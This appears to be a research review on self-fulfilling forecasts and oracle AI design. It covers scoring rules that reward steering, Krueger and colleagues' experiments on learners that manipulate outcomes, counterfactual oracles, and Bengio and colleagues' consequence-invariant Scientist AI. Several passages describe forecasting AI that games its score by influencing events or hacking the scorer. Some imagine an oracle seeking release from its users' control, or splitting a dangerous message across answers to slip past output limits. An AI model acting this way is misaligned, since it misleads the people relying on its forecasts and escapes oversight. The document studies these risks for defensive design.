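### Designing a score to limit the error

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to choose a G whose curvature is everywhere large compared with its slope. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function:

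G(p) = e^(Kp)/K

Its slope is e^(Kp) and its curvature is Ke^(Kp), so the error is at most L_f/K. The designer can make this bound as small as desired by increasing K, but has to know an upper bound on L_f.

With K = 100, the best forecast in the bank-run example is 91.5%, and the true probability is 90.9%. The forecast is now nearly honest, but it still makes a run likely, because this G rises with p and so gives a higher score when a run is more likely. A mirror-image score, with 1 − p in place of p, gives a best forecast of 9.4% and a true probability of 9.8%. The two scores enforce accuracy equally well, but the bank will probably fail only under the first.

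The exponential score also makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 100, misreporting by a given amount lowers the forecaster's expected score about 17 million times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human expert would need enormous payments at one end of the scale and would have almost nothing at stake at the other. An AI system trained on such a score might learn little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, whatever the choice of G, any proper score that guarantees a small error has a ratio between the highest and lowest stakes that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

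Even much milder unevenness may hinder training. One of the five strictly proper scores that Turtel and colleagues compared puts most weight on probabilities near 50%, where it penalizes a small misreport roughly 1,300 times as much as at 10%. After training on this score, the model's calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.095, compared with 0.043 after training on the logarithmic score. The comparison used one training run per score, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

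For three or more outcomes, no choice of score makes the error arbitrarily small. Suppose that three candidates, A, B and C, are running for office, and that A's true chance of winning is 60% plus a fifth of the difference between the forecasts for B and C. The other two always share the remainder equally. Perhaps A's supporters turn out in greater numbers when B seems to be the main rival. Under the quadratic score, the results are:

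| | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.440 |
| Best forecast | 63.6% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 0.455 |
| True chances after the best forecast | 63.6% | 18.2% | 18.2% | |

The forecaster misstates the chances of B and C to make A more likely to win. A different score could reduce this error, but every score allows misstatement in some other case.

With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. Suppose the forecaster moves the forecast sideways, along one of the surface's contour lines, and the public reacts in a way that moves the true distribution uphill. The forecaster loses little score by misreporting where the contour is nearly straight, but the gain depends on how far uphill the truth moves. The contours would have to bend sharply everywhere to penalize every such misreport heavily. But a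 convex closed curve turns through only 360 degrees in total, so a long one must have gentle stretches. With two outcomes, the forecast cannot move sideways, and the exponential score can work.

The impossibility result doesn't settle how large the remaining error must be. For weak influence, the proof shows that no score can guarantee an error below about 0.013 L_f, measured as the distance between the forecast and the true distribution. The quadratic score guarantees an error of at most about 0.82 L_f for three outcomes, so a much better score might exist.

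### Forecasts that affect only which case arises

A forecaster may influence only which circumstances arise. For instance, drivers may use a traffic forecast to choose between two routes, but once they have chosen, the forecast does not change how likely a jam is on each route. In such cases, an accurate conditional forecast always exists, which in this example gives one probability of a jam for each route.

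Boeken and colleagues show that proper scores can still reward a dishonest forecast. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, the forecaster can gain by predicting a terrible jam there. Drivers then take Route B, the forecaster scores well for accurately predicting its traffic, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false.

Their impossibility theorem goes further, because in its proof even the forecast for the chosen route is false. Suppose that the chance of a jam is 50% on Route A and 10% on Route B, and that drivers take Route B only if the forecast for it is exactly 20%. An honest forecaster sends them to Route A and earns an average quadratic score of 0.5. A forecaster who announces 20% for Route B sends them there and earns 0.8. An honest forecast of 10% for Route B would earn 0.82 if drivers took that route, but it sends them to Route A.

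The same construction works for any score that rates a slightly wrong forecast of an easy case above an honest forecast of a hard one. This includes every strictly proper score in common use. A version of the proof also covers drivers who choose at random and sometimes take each route, so occasionally testing both forecasts is not enough. The drivers' reaction in the example is contrived, and the theorem shows only that no such score works for every possible reaction. Boeken and colleagues describe scores that avoid the problem by using more information about how people decide or what they do.

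### Audits and the meaning of honesty

A client could also punish dishonesty directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the scoring of yes-or-no forecasts. Let b be the probability of the event before anyone hears the forecast. The expert's expected penalty is zero when the forecast equals b and increases with the distance between them.

In Chan's first model, called drift, the forecast pulls the true probability towards itself, so that f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b. If the client pays by squared error and the expected penalty is c(p − b)², the expert's best forecast is

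p = b + α(2b − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α)

as long as the denominator is positive and the result is between 0 and 1. With b = 70% and α = 0.25, the best forecast is 80% without an audit, 73.3% if c = 1, and 70.5% if c = 10. Higher penalties bring the forecast closer to b, but it never gets there. The penalty is nearly flat around b, so a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing, while its benefit is proportional to its size. Chan proves that this happens with every strictly proper score and every finite penalty, unless b is 0, 50% or 100%.

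The second model, called reversion, describes forecasts that provoke the opposite reaction. If a candidate seems certain to win, supporters may stay at home, and the race becomes closer. The more confident the forecast, the more the true probability moves towards 50%. Under reversion, the best forecasts are too cautious instead of too bold. The quadratic score then keeps forecasts closer to b than the logarithmic score does, but under drift neither score is better for every b. A client who doesn't know how people will react therefore has little basis for choosing between the two scores.

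Chan's solution is to pay the expert a fixed amount and rely on the audit alone to penalise misreporting. With no score to gain, the expert minimises the penalty by announcing b. This could work for a human expert, but the auditor has to be able to tell how far the forecast was from b, and Chan sees no obvious way to impose the penalty on an AI system. The forecaster also has no reason to find out what b is, unless the audit can detect ignorance as well as lies.

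The audit enforces a different standard of honesty from the one Oesterheld and colleagues use. The two standards agree in the drift model, where b is also the fixed point, but differ in the reversion model. If b is 70%, announcing 70% lowers the true probability to 66.8%, so a reader who relies on the forecast is misinformed. A forecast of 67.5% would match the probability that results from announcing it, but the audit would penalise it. Chan's standard suits a reader who wants to know what would happen without the forecast, while the fixed point suits one who is deciding what to do after hearing it.

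Neither standard determines whether the forecaster is manipulating anyone. Chan notes that if every possible forecast changes the probability, the forecaster can't avoid influencing events, and asks which influence would be best for the user. When there are several fixed points, Oesterheld and colleagues see some value in reaching one by retraining, because the score then doesn't affect which one is reached.

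Sometimes no forecast is honest by the fixed-point standard, as in the threshold example. In a version from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak is certain. The highest-scoring forecast is again 50%, which lets the outbreak happen and earns a quadratic score of 0.50. A forecast of 51% would prevent the outbreak but earn only 0.48.

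## Which learning procedures exploit the feedback loop, and which ignore it?

A forecaster that could gain by influencing the outcomes it predicts may never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. For instance, any supervised learner would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, because it has too little data or gains more from improving in other ways.

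Whether the incentive to steer stays hidden depends heavily on the learning procedure, even when the loss stays the same.

### Two updates for the same loss

In Chan's drift example, an event has a 70% chance if nobody forecasts it, and a forecast of p changes the chance to f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p. Only a forecast of 70% matches the resulting probability, and its expected squared error is 0.210. A forecast of 80% makes the true probability 72.5% but has the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.205.

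Suppose a learner adjusts p by gradient descent. If the true probability is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². With q held fixed, the derivative is 2(p − q). If the learner also counts its effect on q, the steering term adds f′(p)(1 − 2p). With a step size of 0.25, the two updates are:

Influence ignored: p ← p − 0.5(p − f(p))

Influence counted: p ← p − 0.5(p − f(p)) − 0.0625(1 − 2p)

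| Updates made | Influence ignored | Influence counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 78.3% |
| Limit | 70% | 80% |

Both learners take the same first step because the steering term is zero at 50%. After that, one approaches the fixed point and the other approaches the optimal forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues say the first update follows a stop-gradient objective, named after the programming command that makes software treat a quantity as a constant when computing derivatives. They proved that such updates converge to a fixed point if they start near it, the steps are small, and the feedback there is weak enough. For the quadratic score, a sensitivity below 1 is sufficient.

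Ordinary supervised training makes the first update automatically. The developer records the outcome y, which is 0 or 1, and differentiates (p − y)², treating y as a constant. This gives 2(p − y), whose average over the possible outcomes is 2(p − f(p)). The developer doesn't need to know f or tell the program to ignore it.

A learner can instead treat each forecast as an action and compare the scores that different forecasts earn. If it announces 70% and 80% many times each, it will record average errors of about 0.210 and 0.205. These errors include each forecast's influence on the outcome, so the learner will come to prefer 80%. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate a value for each action work this way, as do policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded actions more likely. Replacing supervised training with reinforcement learning can therefore reveal the incentive to steer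 outcomes, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

A learner that accounts for its influence on the outcome may still miss the best forecast. In the bank-run example, such a learner making small updates reaches the optimal forecast of 100% if it starts at 75%, but if it starts at 30% it settles at a local optimum of about 3%, at which the true probability is 8%.

A learner that ignores its influence on outcomes can make accurate forecasts that contain little information. If an event's probability always equals the forecast, a learner that starts at 50% will stay there, and its forecast will always match the true probability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives examples in which the forecasts match the true probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

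### Retraining and prediction markets

Repeated retraining also treats the latest outcomes as given, so it ends near fixed points when it converges.

No-regret learning also holds outcomes fixed when it compares forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare a forecaster with an expert who knows the true probability in each round but not the outcome, and they score both on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's announcements. If the scores and f are continuous, the forecaster's average shortfall against the expert goes to zero exactly when its average forecasting error does. The forecasts may still keep moving between fixed points. If the expert were instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, the forecaster would need to approach optimal forecasts to avoid regret.

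In a prediction market, influence is spread over many traders. Oesterheld and colleagues model the market forecast as an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the market's capital. Each trader earns a proper score, and a trader with weight w has w times the influence of a lone forecaster. In the drift example, a single trader would announce 80%. With ten equal traders, the equilibrium forecast is 70.7%, and with a hundred it is 70.1%. One large trader can still pull the market forecast away from the truth, and then the small traders' own forecasts are more accurate than the market's. The model assumes that every trader knows f and makes only one forecast.

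An accurate market price can still change events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prominent price can, for example, prompt a trailing candidate's supporters to mobilise.

### Experiments with selection among learners

Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training procedure could reveal an incentive to steer. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Because the copies include the learners' parameters, this process can select for steering even if no single learner's gradient favours it.

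In the supervised test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both have a mean of zero, so the intended forecast for each is zero. If the learner's forecast for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero, and so perfectly predictable, in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Plain gradient descent almost never exploited this feedback, but population-based training often did when the population was large.

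The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating counts as steering here because it gives up present reward to improve the agent's future situation. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so only the current reward counted and the agent was supposed to defect.

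Plain policy-gradient training nearly always led to defection. Population-based training with large populations and short intervals often led to cooperation, even with T = 1, when selection used only the latest reward. If five agents are cooperating and one switches to defection, it earns 0.5, so the procedure copies it. But each defector's previous defection soon lowers its reward to −0.5, while the cooperators earn 0, so selection removes the defectors. Selection on current reward can favour cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too.

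A longer time horizon can have the same effect. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation emerged only when the interval length, T, was greater than 1.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and it sometimes led to cooperation without any outer selection. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, defection would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperation −0.5. But a learner that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, which can make the two estimates nearly equal. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. These results required starting the agent with a false memory of earning −0.5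 for defection and as if it had just cooperated. Without such a setup, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to hide the incentive again. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner sacrifices reward to improve its situation, another gets the benefit. With context swapping, none of the 30 Q-learning runs produced mostly cooperative behaviour, and steering in the population-based tests fell close to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

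The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top of the page. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles. Users also came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by changing its users' interests or by changing who used the service.

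Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selects for accuracy. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience was typically almost entirely one type of user. Because some change was inevitable in this simulation, comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection had caused more change than the others, and at low accuracy they had caused less. This pattern depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

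Here, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes under population-based training, and it made learning harder when population-based training was not used. The copies of the environment developed different audiences, so a recommender that had learned to serve one audience could be wrong for the next.

### Four routes to unintended steering

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to steer the outcomes it predicts, even if its developers never train it through a gradient that includes its influence on them.

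Training determines how a network's parameters change, but the finished network may run its own search, comparing several possible forecasts and announcing the one with the highest expected score. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether forecasting models do this. Hudson's experiments do not answer this question, because they deliberately include the forecast's influence in the gradient to test whether competition between predictors removes the resulting manipulation.

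Selection from outside the learner can also favour steering, and this route has the most direct evidence. Besides population-based training, Hudson mentions economic competition, in which companies with better-scoring predictors could displace others. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a search over training settings would favour steering if it ranked learners by total score over a long episode. This route also appears to have no tests from 2025 or 2026, so the main evidence is still the small simulations from 2020.

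Steering could also arise from the way a model generalises after deployment. In an Alignment Forum essay, Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. Suppose that 30% of comparable banks suffered runs before the newspaper published any forecasts. After training on those records, one model might announce 30%, the probability without a forecast. Another might announce 10%, because that forecast would prove accurate once published, and a third might announce 100% to get the best score. All three could have had the same training loss, so the developer can't use it to determine which one training has produced. Rubi and Johannes think a forecaster that ignores all its possible effects would be ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely.

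This route matters for current forecasting models, many of which learn from past events. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 experiments used only events that had already been decided, so they couldn't show how the model would behave if its forecasts could affect the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts. By late 2026, no one appears to have followed up with a direct test of this kind of generalisation.

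Finally, developers might build powerful models by a method other than gradient-based updating. If the method keeps whichever system performs best in the world, the comparison includes each system's influence. Chen and Huang's 2025 algorithm shows that a learner can find the steering direction by comparing the rewards of deployed policies, but it was designed to do so. There also appears to be no evidence from 2025 or 2026 that a non-gradient method has produced steering by accident.

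### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into their tests, but the operator of a real system may not know whether the system's predictions affect anything. Comparing outcomes after different predictions doesn't show whether they do. Patients with a high predicted risk of death will die more often than others even if nobody reads the predictions, because the model assigns higher risk to sicker patients.

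Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, remove this difference by flipping a coin to decide whether each case gets a yes or no prediction. The operator then uses a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. The test needs no trained model, so the operator can run it while collecting the first data. A positive result shows that predictions change outcomes, though not that any particular learner would exploit this.

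Let a and b be the probabilities of the event after each of the two predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed per group, at the usual 5% significance level, as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

In the radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumours have a 50% chance of survival if the prediction leads to treatment and 30% if it doesn't. The formula gives about 47 patients per group for this difference, and about 19,200 patients per group for a difference between 50% and 49%. Tests of these sizes would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many patients. The radiotherapy test would also be unethical, since the coin flip would deny an effective treatment to half the patients.

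In simulations, ten cases per group were enough to detect very large effects, but 10,000 were too few when the two probabilities were almost equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl also used six real datasets with invented responses added. Their test detected effects more consistently than a method that tracks changes in a deployed model's accuracy on positive cases, while using a tenth of the data. They had to reconstruct that method from a published description, so the comparison may not be exact.

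They found no existing dataset designed to study such effects, so they used records from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the left and right positions as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but the women's data showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations. Because a position on a page is not a forecast, the case demonstrates the statistical method more than any effect of predictions. The women's result does not rule out an effect, because the test compares only overall click rates, and differences could cancel out if some customers clicked more on the left and others more on the right.

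## Can a forecast be scored on a world it did not influence?

A forecaster gains by steering events only if those events count towards its score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed to remove this incentive by scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, a design they call a counterfactual oracle. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it from their control, which would earn it the highest possible reward.

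The oracle first answers a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year. A random draw then erases the answer o with a small probability e. After an erasure, nobody ever sees o, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o). Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is therefore

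R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward for answering o is

E[R | o] = e × E[S(F, o) | erased, o] = e × E[S(F, o) | erased]

The first step holds because an answer that someone reads gets zero reward, whatever it causes. The second holds because nobody has seen an erased answer, so F has the same distribution whatever o was. The steering term is therefore zero, and the answer affects the reward only through its accuracy. The best answer is the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

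In Chan's drift example, an event has a 70% chance if nobody hears a forecast, and a forecaster scored by squared error does best by announcing 80%. Suppose instead that a forecast is scored only if it is erased before anyone reads it, which happens with probability e. The expected penalty is then e[(p − 0.7)² + 0.21], and the best forecast is 70% for any e. The forecaster must not be able to influence the random draw that decides whether its forecast is erased. Otherwise it would have a reason to prevent erasures, because it receives no penalty for forecasts that people read. The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation.

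The oracle's answers still influence events when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, which earned between 0 and 25 if nobody read the forecast. If people did read it, the profit became 70% of what the company would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6. Once people read that answer, the company earns 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read the forecast, but not when people did. Even perfect counterfactual answers would have a mean squared error of about 19 when read, if users asked about every company equally often.

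### Four oracles compared

Armstrong later compared four designs in a simulation. In each round an oracle announces a number x from −5 to 5, and the outcome is random with mean f(x), where

f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1
f(x) = x + 1 for x from −1 to 1
f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1

The standard deviation is 0 up to x = −2.5, then 1 up to x = 1, and equal to x after that. The fixed points are −2 and 4. Armstrong also added an exception at 2.5, which represents an answer that tricks people or hacks the scoring system and so has no error.

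The deluded oracle ignores its own influence and announces the average of all past outcomes. The low-bandwidth oracle can announce only 11 whole numbers. It tries them all over 1,000 rounds, then keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The high-bandwidth oracle does the same with 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. The counterfactual oracle averages past outcomes like the deluded oracle, but uses only the 10% of rounds in which an erasure replaces its announcement with 0.

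| Oracle | Final forecast | Mean outcome after that forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded, 69% of runs | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Deluded, 31% of runs | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The deluded oracle has no incentive to steer, yet it does worst. It usually ends up forecasting 4, which is accurate on average, but the outcomes that follow this forecast vary widely. Its loss was lower in the early rounds, while it was still learning. The high-bandwidth oracle has the lowest loss because it finds the hack. Without the hack, its best forecast would have been −2.5, with a loss of 0.25.

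The counterfactual oracle learns that the mean outcome is 1 when its forecast is erased. If it forecasts 1, its expected squared error in erased rounds is 1, all due to chance. Armstrong gives this loss as 0 because he counts only the distance from the mean. The hack works only if people see the number 2.5, so it can't help this oracle. But when people see the forecast of 1, the mean outcome is 2, so the forecast is wrong.

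### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle avoided the hack only because 2.5 is not a whole number. It would have found a hack at 2. The design's safety depends entirely on the list of permitted answers, which the designers must check in advance. At the extreme, the oracle can output only yes or no. Designers who want a longer list could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

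A list of permitted answers limits the harm to that of its worst answer, but the incentive to steer remains because people always read the answer. In the bank-run example, an oracle allowed to say only 10% or 100% will say 100%, which has the higher expected quadratic score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. "Which share will rise most?" is a poor question if investors will buy whichever share the oracle names.

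In return, the oracle can answer questions that make sense only if somebody acts on the answer. Suppose a funder asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder can support the recommended project and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. A counterfactual oracle can't learn this way unless somebody also funds the projects when its answer is erased. Similarly, it can't learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work unless somebody also gives the treatment after an erasure.

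Combining short answers can undo the protection. Suppose designers consider any 5-bit message safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. If two oracles each supply half the reply, each chooses from only 32 messages, but together they may produce a dangerous one. Both oracles could gain from this unless the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. A single oracle rewarded for its total score over many questions could also spread a dangerous message across its answers. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs therefore reward each episode separately.

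### What unread forecasts cost

Counterfactual scoring uses few of the available cases. If the draw erases 1% of answers, an oracle that needs 10,000 scored cases has to answer a million questions. Erasing more answers speeds up learning but leaves users with fewer answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well the model represents a world in which nobody read them. Such a world may be hard to learn about if all the real records come from cases in which people read the answers.

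A deeper problem is that the answer describes a world where nobody received it. *Contest*, a call for good questions to put to an oracle, acknowledges that such an answer may have no real meaning for its readers, but says a surprising amount of useful work is still possible.

Heitzig objects that if a forecast assumes a person will never read it, and the outcome depends on what she believes, then it describes the wrong world once she has read it. He directs this at earlier proposals for Scientist AI, including *The Scientist AI*, an overview by LawZero, the organisation developing the design. The objection is right about many everyday forecasts. For example, a driver learns little from hearing that a bypass would be clear if nobody read the forecast, because thousands of other drivers have read it too.

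But a warning should often be scored on the world where nobody reads it, because its readers need to know what will happen if they don't act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent what they predict. In Boeken and colleagues' outbreak example, any forecast above 50% triggers distancing that always works, so the forecast that scores highest on what actually happens is one that lets the outbreak occur. If policy makers would do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle announces a 100% chance of an outbreak, and they prevent it by imposing distancing.

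Heitzig's own method also needs the counterfactual answer, because every range he would report includes the probability the event would have if the oracle declined to answer. His objection is therefore a stronger reason to make sure readers know which question the oracle answered than to reject the counterfactual question.

Patients can die if the hospital misunderstands the question a counterfactual oracle is answering. The oracle would forecast 50% survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours, because the hospital treats them if it sees no forecast. That is below the hospital's cutoff, so they would go untreated and more of them would die. Counterfactual scoring removes the oracle's incentive to cause such harm, but an honest answer can still cause it.

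### How the channel can reopen

The guarantee also fails if people respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. The first oracle's score then depends on a world in which they probably read the second one's answer. Take the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, and suppose each answer has a 10% chance of erasure. With one backup oracle, the first oracle's best answer rises from 6 to about 7.6. If people keep asking new oracles until they get an answer, somebody always reads a forecast, and the only consistent answer is the self-fulfilling 10.5. The erasures then achieve nothing, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again.

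Rubi and Johannes add in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that safety depends on exactly which counterfactual the designers choose and how the trained model represents it internally. Neither erased cases nor historical records can show which rule the oracle has learned when several rules have the same training loss.

Long free-text answers carry a more speculative risk. Suppose people ask the oracle for the text of a report due next year. If a hostile AI took control in a world where an erasure had occurred, it could publish a manipulative message as the report. An accurate oracle would predict that message, and people would read it in worlds without an erasure. The hostile AI would gain nothing in its own world, so the danger depends on whether it would sacrifice something there to gain power in a counterfactual world without an erasure.

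### Training without regard to consequences

Counterfactual scoring is meant to prevent a reward-seeking oracle from gaining reward through its influence on the world. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences about the world. Their Scientist AI is trained on a fixed dataset of n records to approximate the Bayesian posterior P_n, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and those records. The training objective J(Q) is zero if the predictor Q matches P_n on every question, and positive otherwise.

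The basic requirement is that the objective, the updates and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error after deployment would break this rule, because a checkpoint could achieve low error by making events more predictable. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection produced steering even when gradient descent alone almost never did.

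The complete system may still consider consequences, but only in the separate, auditable scaffold and its guardrail, which decide what to release.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

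J(σQ) = J(Q)

and an update from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as one from Q to Q′. If training rewarded predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely futures, swapping the futures would change which predictors it favoured, and the condition would fail.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true if the system releases it. A predictor could therefore stay accurate while steering the marker towards +3, by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +3 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Swapping left and right is a permitted relabelling here, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a right step from −1 the same probability as a left step from +1. The steering predictor gives them 75% and 25%, so it fails. But a predictor that steers towards 0 passes,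 because its forecasts on one side of 0 mirror those on the other. The symmetry requirement therefore doesn't prevent steering towards a target that the relabelling leaves in place.

The posterior P_n satisfies the symmetry exactly. Real predictors make uneven errors, so Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the training process instead of on each predictor produced during training. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the basic rule about rewards and selection.

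### The safety bound

Even without any reward for steering, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They group predictors into bands of similar training loss and define two numbers. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

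probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Within each band, the fraction of dangerous predictors after training is at most C times the original fraction, and so at most CR. The average over the bands is therefore also at most CR. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is no limit on a probability.

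The argument therefore requires both numbers to be small, which the theorem doesn't prove. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and real errors may have a common cause. If a single flaw, such as a failure to recognise slow-acting harm, caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be as high as 1%.

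They expect C to be small because, under consequence invariance, training has no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors. But training could still favour something that correlates with dangerousness. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small there, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

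Safety also requires that an honest predictor behind the guardrail be safe over the whole deployment. Many individually acceptable answers can together create a large risk. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1, and the effects added up, the probability of harm could rise from 1% to almost 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat safety over the whole deployment as a separate assumption. If that assumption holds, and the predictor approaches P_n with enough computation, the system becomes safe in the limit without any assumption about R or C. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect predictors before that limit.

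The paper's guarantee covers harm that a single predictor might cause because of its hidden goals. It does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or interactions between several predictors. It also does not establish that the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The paper sets requirements for a system but does not test a finished one.

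### Does the invariance survive retraining?

A predictor trained once on a fixed dataset would eventually go out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow a new training run on a larger dataset that includes observations made after deployment, treated as ordinary records. They liken this to Bayesian updating, which weighs hypotheses only by how well they explain the evidence. In their formal model, the outputs of earlier predictors can cause a predictor's training data, but the predictor's own outputs can't. The current predictor gains nothing in its own training by manipulating the records its successor will use.

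Each run can therefore be consequence-invariant even though earlier predictions affected its data. In the radiotherapy example, if the records included each patient's treatment, a successor could attribute the lower survival of patients with fast-growing tumours to the lack of treatment. Without that information, the harmful forecast could persist, as it does under ordinary retraining.

The Scientist AI's data format offers some protection because it separates direct observations from claims and attaches a source and date to each claim. An earlier forecast would therefore appear as a claim the system made on a certain date, and a successor could then learn how outcomes respond to forecasts. But the records would also have to show who read the forecast and what they did in response, and the paper doesn't provide a finished method for recording this.

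Without that information, a series of invariant runs could behave like ordinary retraining. If each of the newspaper's predictors learned only how often banks failed after its predecessor's forecasts, the forecasts would again approach 10% or 90%, depending on the first one. The series would move towards a self-fulfilling forecast, which would be harmful at 90%, even though no training run rewarded steering.

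Developers could also bring the incentive back by reusing, for the next generation, the prior, data sources or network design whose last predictor had been most accurate after deployment. This would select for influence as well as skill. Bengio and colleagues rule this out in their introduction by requiring that deployment outcomes not shape the selection of future predictors. Their formal requirement, however, covers only a single training process, so a developer could follow it within every run and still break the broader rule between runs. This would be hard to avoid in practice, because a company would normally want to replace a design that had performed badly.

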